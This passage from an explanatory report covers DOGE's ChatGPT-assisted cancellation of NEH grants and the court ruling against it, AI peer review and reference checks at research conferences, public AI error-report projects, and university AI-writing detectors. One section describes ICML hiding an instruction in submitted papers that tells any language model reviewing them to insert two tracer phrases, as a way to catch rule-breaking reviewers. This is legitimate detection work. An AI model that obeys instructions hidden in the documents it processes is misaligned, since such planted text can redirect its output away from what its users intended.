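Fox gave McDonald a list that combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, which he put in a column headed "DEI Rationale". He did not tell McDonald that the answers came from ChatGPT. On 31 March he wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

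McDonald replied on 1 April that where the rationale showed no connection with DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email he conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters from an address outside NEH, with a McDonald signature that DOGE had typed.

The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision, and McDonald testified that he had. McMahon rejected this because of McDonald's email, and because McDonald could not explain why certain grants had survived when similar ones had not. McDonald objected only to cancelling particular grants, and testified that he understood the overall aim to be a "clean slate" after the Biden years.

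His objections show that a person could catch some of the errors by reading the one-line reasons. But meaningful human involvement requires the authority to change the result, which McDonald had only formally. Fox and Cavanaugh had that authority in practice but did not use it to check the model. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, by comparison, reviewers kept 38% of the proposals that the models flagged in 2025.

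A better model would not have saved many grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE had labelled as DEI, which means it cancelled about 420 without the label, or roughly nine in ten of the unlabelled grants. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection, although a "yes" did rule out keeping it, as Cavanaugh confirmed. ChatGPT mainly supplied a written reason for cancelling grants that DOGE would probably have cancelled anyway.

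### What the grantees were told

The letter gave grantees other reasons. One version said that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It did not mention DEI, the ratings or ChatGPT. The second reason amounts to an accusation, but DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken its grant's terms. In May 2025 DOGE also published a list of cancelled grants on X and said that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

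The letter gave grantees no way to object. It said "adherence to the traditional notification process is not possible", invited only urgent questions and warned of a possible audit. Federal regulations let recipients challenge some kinds of termination, but Authors Guild (2026), the writers' association that brought one of the lawsuits, says the grantees had no opportunity to appeal. Some grantees learned only from NEH staff who had made the decision. The agency's chief information officer told one of them, "DOGE did indeed cancel your award."

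An internal appeal would have helped only if it went to someone who could overrule DOGE, because McDonald had already raised some of the objections a grantee would have raised and DOGE had dismissed them. Grantees would still have benefited from knowing why their grants were cancelled. The owner of the flap-book project could have answered a claim about "inclusivity" in a paragraph, but she had no way to answer an unexplained statement that her project did not fit the agency's priorities.

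Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the trade in stolen antiquities. By her account, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write the book. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start.

### How the evidence came out

Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies, sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and several grantees followed on 12 May, and the court joined the two cases. At that point the plaintiffs did not have the prompt, the spreadsheet of answers or McDonald's email.

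In July 2025 McMahon issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the cancellations and stopped the government from spending the money elsewhere. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim, but she was not yet persuaded that DOGE had acted without authority, because they could not show what it had done.

The government had produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None of them explained how the grants had been selected or mentioned keywords or AI. In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, from which the court first learned that ChatGPT had been used. The plaintiffs used these documents and the depositions to ask for judgment in March 2026, and this time they also won on the question of DOGE's authority.

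People who sue can therefore obtain evidence that people who complain or appeal usually can't, because a court can order an institution to hand over its files and order its officials to answer questions under oath. Even so, the plaintiffs were lucky that Fox had kept the model's answers in a spreadsheet and pasted its reasons into the lists he circulated. If he had asked ChatGPT for a score from 1 to 100 and kept only the number, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show that race or religion had affected the result. Fox and Cavanaugh had also exchanged messages on Signal, an app that can delete them automatically. McMahon criticised the government for failing to preserve records, but she refused to penalise it, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

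Most people who lose a grant cannot afford a lawsuit like this. The associations and the Authors Guild could share the work, and McMahon certified the Guild's case as a class action, so the ruling also protects grantees who never sued.

### The grounds of the ruling

On 7 May 2026 McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held the cancellations unlawful for three reasons.

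The first was viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment forbids. The government may choose its own message, but NEH pays for other people's speech. Its grantees own their work, and NEH's standard disclaimer says that their views are not necessarily the agency's. The government therefore could not cancel a grant out of dislike for the project's ideas. McMahon also held that it could not punish grantees for a perceived association with the previous administration. This holding covered the grants that DOGE had cancelled without a DEI label.

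The second was the denial of equal protection. Fox's keywords and many of ChatGPT's reasons picked out projects because they concerned Black people, Jews, women, gay people or other groups. Sorting by race or religion must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. McMahon found that the government had hardly tried to show this, and that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test.

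The third was that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH's grants to the agency's chairperson, and no law gave DOGE any. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if the ratings had been more accurate. The government argued that a court would have to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon answered that this did not matter, because the label led to cancellation whether or not it was correct. The Albany house makes the process look absurd, and a more accurate rating would have spared its grant. The Colfax documentary is legally the more serious case, because Fox stood by the reason given.

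### What the judge said about ChatGPT

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who excused her behaviour by saying, "The devil made me do it." She pointed out that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She added that lawyers who file citations invented by a chatbot could make the same excuse, but courts still punish them.

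She returned to the point in the equal protection section, writing that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT". Once the government adopts AI-generated classifications in an official action, she wrote, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She was rejecting a defence to the first two claims, not adding a separate ground for the ruling. Theposited defence has no bearing on the third claim, because DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves.

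McMahon's order bars the government from cancelling these grants on the same or similar grounds, by any method, but leaves NEH free to run its programmes lawfully. She did not hold that using AI to assess grants is unlawful in itself. Nor did she base the decision on the federal rules on high-impact AI, or set any standard for testing a model or reviewing its output.

McMahon did not decide the claim closest to those matters. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground for courts to overturn agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Authors Guild's lawyers conceded that recent Supreme Court orders appeared to keep this claim out of her court, and she did not need it to decide the case. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a careless AI rating would be enough to overturn a decision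 if the officials had the authority to make it and used a lawful criterion.

Hidden bias would also be harder to challenge. Fox defended the model's racial reasons under oath, so the criterion was clear. If an agency asked a neutral question and the model marked down projects about one group, the plaintiffs would have to find the pattern and then prove that the agency intended to discriminate.

### The government's other arguments

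The government argued that a new administration may change what it funds and need not fund every kind of speech. McMahon agreed that it may set lawful priorities for future grants. But in the Supreme Court cases the government cited, officials were applying limits Congress had set. Here, Congress had told NEH to support the culture of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE cancelled grants because they did so.

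On equal protection, the government denied sorting grants by race or similar traits and said it needed only a rational purpose, such as rewarding merit or cutting waste. McMahon found the denial "blatantly contradicted by the evidence". DOGE had never compared the projects' merit, and she saw no reason a study of Chinese American veterans would waste more money than one of veterans in Texas.

The government's best argument was that the case was in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, claims for more than $10,000 under a government contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that applied this idea to cancelled grants. In one of them Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought that an ordinary federal court probably could not hear a challenge to the cancellations themselves. McMahon replied that those orders concerned claims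 under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas the plaintiffs in her case relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear such claims or order the government to withdraw a decision, so if the government were right, no court could.

This answer is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The answer also limited what the plaintiffs could win. McMahon could cancel the termination notices, but she stated that her order did not require "the immediate payment of grant funds". *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that another federal court made a similar distinction in August 2026, when it ruled against the mass freeze but said that agencies cannot be forced to pay.

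### Reinstatement and payment

The preliminary injunction of July 2025 did not restore the grants, and McMahon noted in her final ruling ten months later that the cancellations were still in effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every grantee.

On 17 June 2026, more than 14 months after the cancellations, NEH set out how it would comply. Under the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), each grantee seeking reinstatement must submit a form showing that the project can still go ahead. Grantees can draw money only after NEH issues a revised award notice. NEH warned that processing the forms could take several months because it was short of staff. It may close the grant of anyone who has not responded by 30 November 2026, and it may refuse to reinstate a project that has changed too much or no longer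 has qualified people to run it.

Grantees get extra time based on how much they had left. William Goldstein, for example, was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. He had almost five months left, so under NEH's formula he would get 15 months from the date of reinstatement. NEH still owed him $10,000 of his $60,000, due in July 2025, so even the fastest reinstatement would have paid him about a year late.

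NEH will also reimburse project costs incurred while the grant was cancelled, if the original award would have allowed them. This helps people who kept working at their own expense, including those who have since finished. But NEH will not add money to make up for the cancellation, so a scholar who turned down another fellowship to accept the grant gets nothing for that loss.

In its instructions, NEH attributes the reinstatements to the May ruling and does not mention a government appeal. The plaintiffs' own appeal to the Second Circuit concerns their claims about NEH's closed programmes and staff cuts, not whether the government lawfully cancelled the grants. McMahon dismissed those claims in July 2025, and the associations announced that they would challenge the decision, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS, AHA, and MLA Commend Court Decision Granting Preliminary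 Injunction*.

It is unclear how many grantees have received their money. If NEH does not pay, grantees may have to bring a second lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims. The Authors Guild said after the ruling that it was considering one. Even if NEH follows its procedure, a grantee who sent in the form at the end of November could be waiting in the spring of 2027, two years after the letter.

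## AI reviews and AI error reports on research papers

Nobody showed the NEH grantees the reasons ChatGPT gave for flagging their projects, so the grantees could not respond. In scientific publishing, authors can normally reply to reviewers' criticism of their paper, and an editor or committee weighs both. AI now writes some of the criticism. Conferences use it in confidential reviews before publication, and independent groups use it to publicly report errors in published papers. Authors can contest both by replying, but their reply to a confidential review can prevent the damage, while a reply to a public report usually comes after it.

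### The AAAI-26 pilot

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the large conferences where AI researchers publish their work. It received more than 30,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers did this.

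The system examined each paper in five steps, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another automated check flagged problems, such as reviews that revealed an author's identity, and people inspected what it flagged. The whole job took less than 24 hours, which was too fast for anyone to verify each criticism. It cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

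The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no score or recommendation. This was sensible, since a committee member can check a specific criticism against the paper but has little use for a mark of 48 on its own. Senior committee members could use both the AI and human reviews to decide which papers went on to a second phase. Authors whose papers reached that phase could answer every review, including the AI one, before the final decision. Authors whose papers failed in the first phase received the reviews with the rejection, when it was too late to reply.

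A false criticism could therefore do the most harm to authors who had no chance to correct it. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) begins its answer to who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful by stressing that humans make all the decisions. But in the first phase, those humans would know that a criticism was wrong only if they had checked it themselves.

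### What authors and reviewers thought of the AI reviews

Authors and committee members could rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, finding them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. About 54% judged the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

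The survey was voluntary, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied about two-thirds of the responses on human reviews but less than a third of those on AI reviews. Authors also liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because only the human reviewers had scored their papers.

Of the committee members who responded, 14% said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 56% said it had not. Nearly half thought it had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and almost as many thought it had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find.

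Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It was weakest on flaws in a paper's significance. The step that checked significance caught 53% of these, but only 45% appeared in the finished reviews, so the system lost some correct criticisms while editing.

These figures measure how many flaws the system found, not how often it criticised something that was right. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms either, and combining the systems would also combine those.

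*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports the share of flags on unaltered papers that a panel judged clearly false. Excluding two open-weight models, this share was under 9% for every system on astrophysics papers. On machine-learning papers, most systems stayed under 10%, but the worst reached 22.7%. At 10%, a review with ten criticisms would contain about one false criticism, which authors can deal with if they have the right to reply. UT Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a follow-up study, at a different conference, that directly compares the factual accuracy of AI reviews.

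### Reviewers who used AI without permission

Authors at AAAI knew which review came from an AI system. In autumn 2025, authors at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) suspected that some reviewers had let AI write their reviews, and several withdrew their papers, according to The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs*.

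ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both detectors marked a review as entirely AI-written, ICLR alerted the area chair, who oversees a group of papers. The chairs treated the alert as one possible sign of a poor review. ICLR explains that detectors are far from perfect and it did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the writing but reached reasonable judgements.

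Authors could report a bad review to the chairs in a confidential message with evidence. In a statement during the review period, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. This rule made a complaint fairly easy to prove, because an author could point to the false claim in the review without having to show who or what had written it.

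The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) punished reviewers for using AI after they had agreed not to. It divided reviewers for its 2026 conference into two groups. One could use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, and the other had agreed not to use it. To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in every paper, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

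A review containing both phrases is much stronger evidence than a detector's classification of someone's style. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that the method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every case, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden instruction. The method was public for most of the review period, so it probably caught only careless reviewers.

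ICML deleted the offending reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work (the figure of 398 comes from another version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues). ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that breaking the assigned rule could lead to rejection of the reviewer's own submissions, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* added that this could happen "regardless of the merit of the submission".

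The penalty also affected co-authors who had broken no rule. A doctoral student could lose a paper because her supervisor pasted someone else's paper into a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues describe no appeal route. Few reviewers could have disputed the evidence, but an appeal would still have let co-authors argue that the penalty was too harsh on them.

In 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) ran an AI detector on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the 969 submissions, 77 of them on the detector's score alone, and gave no normal right of appeal. Another 123 submissions had slightly lower scores, and NeurIPS gave their authors until 15 June to show from earlier drafts that they had followed the rule.

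The authors with the highest scores therefore had the least opportunity to reply. The track chairs had good evidence that false alarms were rare. They cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%, and in their own test the detector scored all 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, below 50%. That result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, which would mean up to 18 wrongly flagged papers among 969. The chairs argue that the research community shouldn't have to sort out borderline cases, so authors who use AI heavily should keep records. But a falsely flagged author may have used no AI and so had no reason to keep records.

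### Invented references

Checking references looks more reliable than judging style, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, but it still produces false alarms. For example, ICLR's automated checker flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs reviewed each flagged reference and programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references and opened an appeal channel for mistakes.

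The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran its check much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. It found more than 100 with references to non-existent work. ACL says human experts confirmed the flags before it rejected the papers, and acknowledges that some authors may already have made travel plans. Its executive later decided that anyone whose paper was rejected would have to resubmit it in the normal way. In its statement, ACL doesn't mention giving authors a chance to explain or replace a reference before it rejected their papers.

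Confirming that a reference is false doesn't settle what should happen to the paper. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, lists the options conferences have, including retraction, correction and, for new submissions, rejection. The NeurIPS board has argued that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since the authors may only have asked a language model to format a citation.

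李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a similar case with a harsher outcome. Two scientists had used Microsoft Copilot to turn identification numbers into formatted references for a commentary in the journal PNAS, without checking the results. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026 because of the references and because the scientists had used AI to make a figure.

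Tools can disagree about how many references are false. In *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, 林 (2026) describes a test in which a journalist, by arrangement with the journal IEEE Access, submitted a paper about research that nobody had done. One tool flagged 12 references as invented, while another could not verify 24. A reference that a tool cannot verify may still be real, so an editor who treated all 24 as invented might wrongly accuse an author of inventing 12 of them.

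The most prominent public list came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. It scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and published 100 references that it considered invented by AI, along with the titles of about 50 papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues write in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that the tool flags any reference it can't find online, so it raises false alarms more often than it misses errors. Staff therefore checked each reference on the list. Some were easy to check, such as one whose author was "Firstname Lastname and Others".

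Shmatko and colleagues do not mention notifying the authors before publication. One team later replied that a mistake had occurred in generating its reference, and supplied the real paper it had meant to cite. GPTZero added the reply below the table but left the original entry unchanged. In the reply, the team admits the error but also shows that it had a real source, which matters to anyone who suspects it of making up sources.

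GPTZero also labelled some papers as probably written wholly or partly by AI. The human check it describes covered only the references, and readers can't verify the AI-writing label by looking something up. The company also had a commercial interest in producing a long list. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check future submissions after a similar earlier investigation.

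### Black Spatula and YesNoError

GPTZero looked for one kind of error, but two earlier projects, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, used language models to search published papers for many kinds, including wrong calculations, weak methods and misleading figures. The Black Spatula Project began after a paper on toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils turned out to contain a simple arithmetic mistake. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers, while YesNoError had covered more than 37,000 in two months.

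The Black Spatula Project had people check the AI's findings and contacted authors before going public. On its web page, the project asks volunteer experts to verify results but sets no formal rule for contacting authors. Its founder, Steve Newman, told Nature that finding these experts was the main bottleneck. Volunteers also tried the models on papers whose authors had already withdrawn them, a good way to test a tool without accusing anyone new.

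YesNoError posted its findings on a website, and people had not checked most of them when heise online reported on them. YesNoError's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers* later listed 40,318 papers processed and 1,333 flagged. Of the flagged papers, 1,256 had a writing problem and only 180 had a mathematical one. One entry reports a misspelled drug name, which is too minor for a public list of scientific errors.

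Another entry, about formatting code left around brand names in a paper on sweetened drinks, looks like a false alarm. The code probably came from the software that converted the paper into text for the AI, so readers of the published paper would not have seen it. AAAI's reviewers also reported misread equations and tables, so more than one tool makes this kind of mistake.

Heise online gives Black Spatula's false-alarm rate as about 10%, without saying what it is a percentage of. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 papers, 20 of which contain a serious error, and finds 14 of those. If 10% of its flags are wrong, it raises one or two false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, it raises 98 false alarms, and seven of every eight flags are wrong. YesNoError's site gives neither rate.

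The entries on that site show no replies from authors, so a visitor can't tell whether an author has fixed an error, disputed it or never heard of it. A case from ERROR, a programme in which people check published papers for mistakes, shows what a reply can add. The Transmitter's *bounty hunting for blunders* reports that the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies covered by a review article and found mistakes, none of which affected its results. The article's author, Jan Wessel, then had his trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel told the journal's editor, who decided that no correction was necessary.

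Publishing only aggregate figures avoids accusing individuals. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers and gives a few examples. False alarms can still inflate that average, but they do little harm to any one author.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

| Arrangement | Who deals with a false alarm | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
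| Private AI feedback before submission | The authors | Time to read and dismiss it |
| AAAI-26 AI review | The committee, and authors who reach the second phase | Time to rebut it, or a rejection with no reply |
| ICLR reference check | The conference's chairs | Their time, or a rejected paper and an appeal if they get it wrong |
| Black Spatula | Volunteer experts, then the author if they miss it | Their time and a private exchange |
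| GPTZero's list | Company staff, then the named authors if staff miss it | The authors' reputation |
| YesNoError | Anyone who reads the entry, including the author | The author's reputation and the time to get it corrected |

Mistakes do the least harm in private feedback. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered such feedback through a Google tool on about 4,500 papers. Only the authors could see the comments, so they could fix real errors and ignore false ones.

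How careful a checker is also depends on who has to deal with its mistakes. YesNoError spent about 30 cents on each paper. If an author spends an hour dealing with a false entry, her time is worth far more than the project spent to produce it, and the project has little financial reason to prevent the next one. When volunteers or conference chairs have to check every flag themselves, they soon want a tool that raises fewer flags.

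YesNoError could have had people check the 1,333 papers it flagged, though this would have been slow. At half an hour per paper, one person would need about four months to check them all, or 90 hours to check only the 180 with a flagged mathematical problem.

### Publishing quickly or checking first

The kitchen-utensil paper shows why speed matters. It understated the safe limit for a chemical by a factor of ten, and people threw away their spatulas. *how did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024) notes that a press release pointed out the mistake on 6 December 2024. A New York Times article published four days later, and updated on 17 December, still did not mention it. If the critics had first spent a month corresponding with the authors, more articles would have repeated the wrong figure. Authors may also have reasons to delay, and journals can be slow. PNAS took nine months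 to retract the commentary with the invented references.

The case for checking first also rests on the fact that corrections spread poorly. An accusation can be wrong too, and colleagues who see a researcher's name on a list of errors may never see the later note that clears her. A similar dispute arose in 2016 over statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent statistics in psychology papers. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, complained that authors could not tell whether a report was a friendly reminder to type more carefully or an accusation of misconduct.

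How long to wait before publishing an error report depends on how easily readers can check the claim and how much harm the error is doing in the meantime. Anyone with a calculator could confirm the mistake about the utensils, and households were acting on it, so publishing within a day or two was reasonable. By contrast, YesNoError reported that a study of engineered bacteria in mice lacked a control group. Judging that takes an expert, and a two-week wait would probably have hurt nobody. Invented references are easy to confirm but rarely urgent, and the conference was already over, so GPTZero could have written to the authors first.

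### A procedure for public error reports

Suppose an AI tool flags the marine biologist's latest paper for giving a sound level as 103 in one place and 1,000 in another. The first figure is 10³ in the paper, but the conversion software lost the superscript. A good procedure would dismiss this flag at the first step and handle real errors in the later ones.

1. A person who knows the field compares the flag with the published paper, not with the text that the software extracted. She also decides whether the error affects a result, and drops spelling mistakes.
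2. If the flag survives, she writes privately to the author. The message quotes the passage, shows the calculation, names the tool and the person who checked it, and asks whether there is an explanation. It does not suggest misconduct unless there is separate evidence of it.
3. The author gets a fixed time to reply, perhaps two weeks, or two days if people may be acting on a dangerous figure. After that the checker may publish without a reply, so the author can't block a report by staying silent.
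4. The published report places the author's reply directly beside the finding, even if the checker finds it unconvincing. It also gives the date of the notice, so readers can see how long the author had.
5. If the author is right, the checker removes the finding and announces this wherever it publicised the original. A short note stays at the old address for people who follow a link to it. If the error is real, the journal decides between a correction and a retraction, and the report links to the outcome.

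Someone other than the original checker should settle disputes, because a person who has already confirmed a flag has a reason to defend it. A volunteer project could ask a second expert, who would see the paper, the flag and the reply but not who confirmed the flag. A company that sells an error-checking tool should send disputes to someone outside the company.

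## AI-writing detectors and misconduct charges at universities

A student accused of having AI write her essay cannot check the charge the way an author can redo a sum that an AI tool reports as wrong. The charge often starts with a percentage from an AI-writing detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. Drawing on ten years of building plagiarism-detection tools, Goldbach (2026) explains in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a copied paragraph has a dated original, which settles the matter in a hearing, but AI-written text has no original to find.

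### What the percentage means

Many universities use the detector that the plagiarism-software company Turnitin launched in 2023. It looks for passages with highly predictable language, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, and reports the percentage of the text that it attributes to AI. Other detectors give the chance that AI wrote the text. In a New York case discussed below, Turnitin scored a student's essay 100% AI, while two other detectors gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

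None of these numbers is the probability that the student cheated. That probability also depends on how many students use AI, which a detector can't measure from one essay. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
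| 10% (1,000 essays) | 850 | 90 | 10% |
| 2% (200 essays) | 170 | 98 | 37% |

In general, if p is the share of essays written by AI, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest essays it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The detector is equally good in both rows. Its maker could truthfully advertise a 1% false-alarm rate even at a university where more than a third of the flagged students had done nothing wrong.

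The risk of a false flag also adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 30 honest essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once is likely to do so again. A few students may therefore get several false flags while most get none.

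If AI use is common, nearly all flags are correct. At 50% AI use, the same detector would produce 4,250 correct flags and 50 false ones. Turnitin estimates that more than half of Australian university assignments now involve some form of AI (Shukur, 2026, *More than half of Australian university students use AI*). But some of that use is allowed. A correct flag doesn't show whether the student broke a rule, because the detector doesn't check what the lecturer permitted.

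### How accurate detectors are now

In the best-known test cited against detectors, seven of them wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Goldbach cites this result as evidence that detectors are unreliable, but the test dates from 2023 and did not include Turnitin's tool. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, and the audits that the NeurIPS chairs relied on in 2026 found a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The University of Melbourne, which still uses Turnitin's detector, complains that the debate has often been about free online tools known to be poor.

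The newer results don't settle the matter for students. A low false-positive rate for one commercial detector on research papers is weak evidence of how a different detector will perform on first-year essays, and an average can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, and a fifth of them write in a second language. In both groups, AI wrote 10% of the essays. If the detector wrongly flags 4% of the second-language writers' honest essays and 0.25% of everyone else's, the second-language writers would get 72 false flags and the others 18. The detector would wrongly flag only 1% of honest essays overall, but second-language writers would get four-fifths of the false flags.

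A university could estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on essays that its students submitted before ChatGPT existed, since any flags on those would almost certainly be false. But Turnitin trained its detector partly on student writing from its archive, which goes back roughly two decades. Old essays submitted through Turnitin may be in that training data, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Typed-up answers from supervised handwritten exams would make a fairer test. If the detector flagged none of 300 such answers by second-language writers, the university could be fairly confident that the false-positive rate for that group was below about 1%, at least for exam prose.

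### The Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

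These proportions are hard to reconcile with the documents. If only 10% of referrals concerned something other than AI, and these made up half of the confirmed breaches, then at most 20% of all referrals ended in a confirmed breach. Since a quarter were dismissed, more than half would have ended in some other way. Some may have led to a finding of "poor academic practice", which ACU lecturers can make themselves in minor cases.

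The share of cases dismissed is also not the detector's error rate, because it covers all kinds of misconduct, some of the students whose cases ACU dismissed may have used AI, and some innocent students may have accepted a finding to get it over with. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. Outsiders in Britain have trouble finding out too. In ICO's *Anglia Ruskin University Higher Education Corporation* (2026), the regulator let a university withhold information on misconduct investigations and referrals that cited a particular AI detector, because the information was commercially sensitive.

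ACU and the ABC also disagree about how the university used the detector. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. The emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that ACU regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had marked as 84% AI-written, sent the university dozens of pages to show otherwise. When the student asked for further evidence against them, ACU sent back a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

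ACU's integrity officers asked accused students for their handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories. Broadley said the university no longer did this. The students who spoke to the ABC said they had to prove their innocence to staff who knew little about their subjects. They also said they had little time to reply but then waited months for a result.

Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one. ACU told another student that ten weeks was within its own time limit for issuing an infringement. Broadley conceded that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

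ACU's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) told staff on 12 March 2025 that the university would pilot turning the detector off from 17 March. According to CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a consultancy's blog post, the university was concerned that the tool was unreliable and missed AI-written text, that students could not see how it worked, and that it did not distinguish light AI help from a wholly generated essay. The ABC found that ACU had known of problems for more than a year.

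Lecturers can still refer students they suspect, but they have to supply other evidence. Disputes have continued. In September 2025, six months after the switch-off, a student complained online about an accusation of using AI to create a patient's heart rate, and wondered how else one could write it.

### What the English and Welsh ombudsman expects

Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note*, published with six case summaries in July 2025, puts the burden of proof on the university, which must show on the balance of probability that the student did what it alleges. The university must also tell the student in writing which rule she may have broken and why it thinks so, and give her all the relevant evidence, including detector reports.

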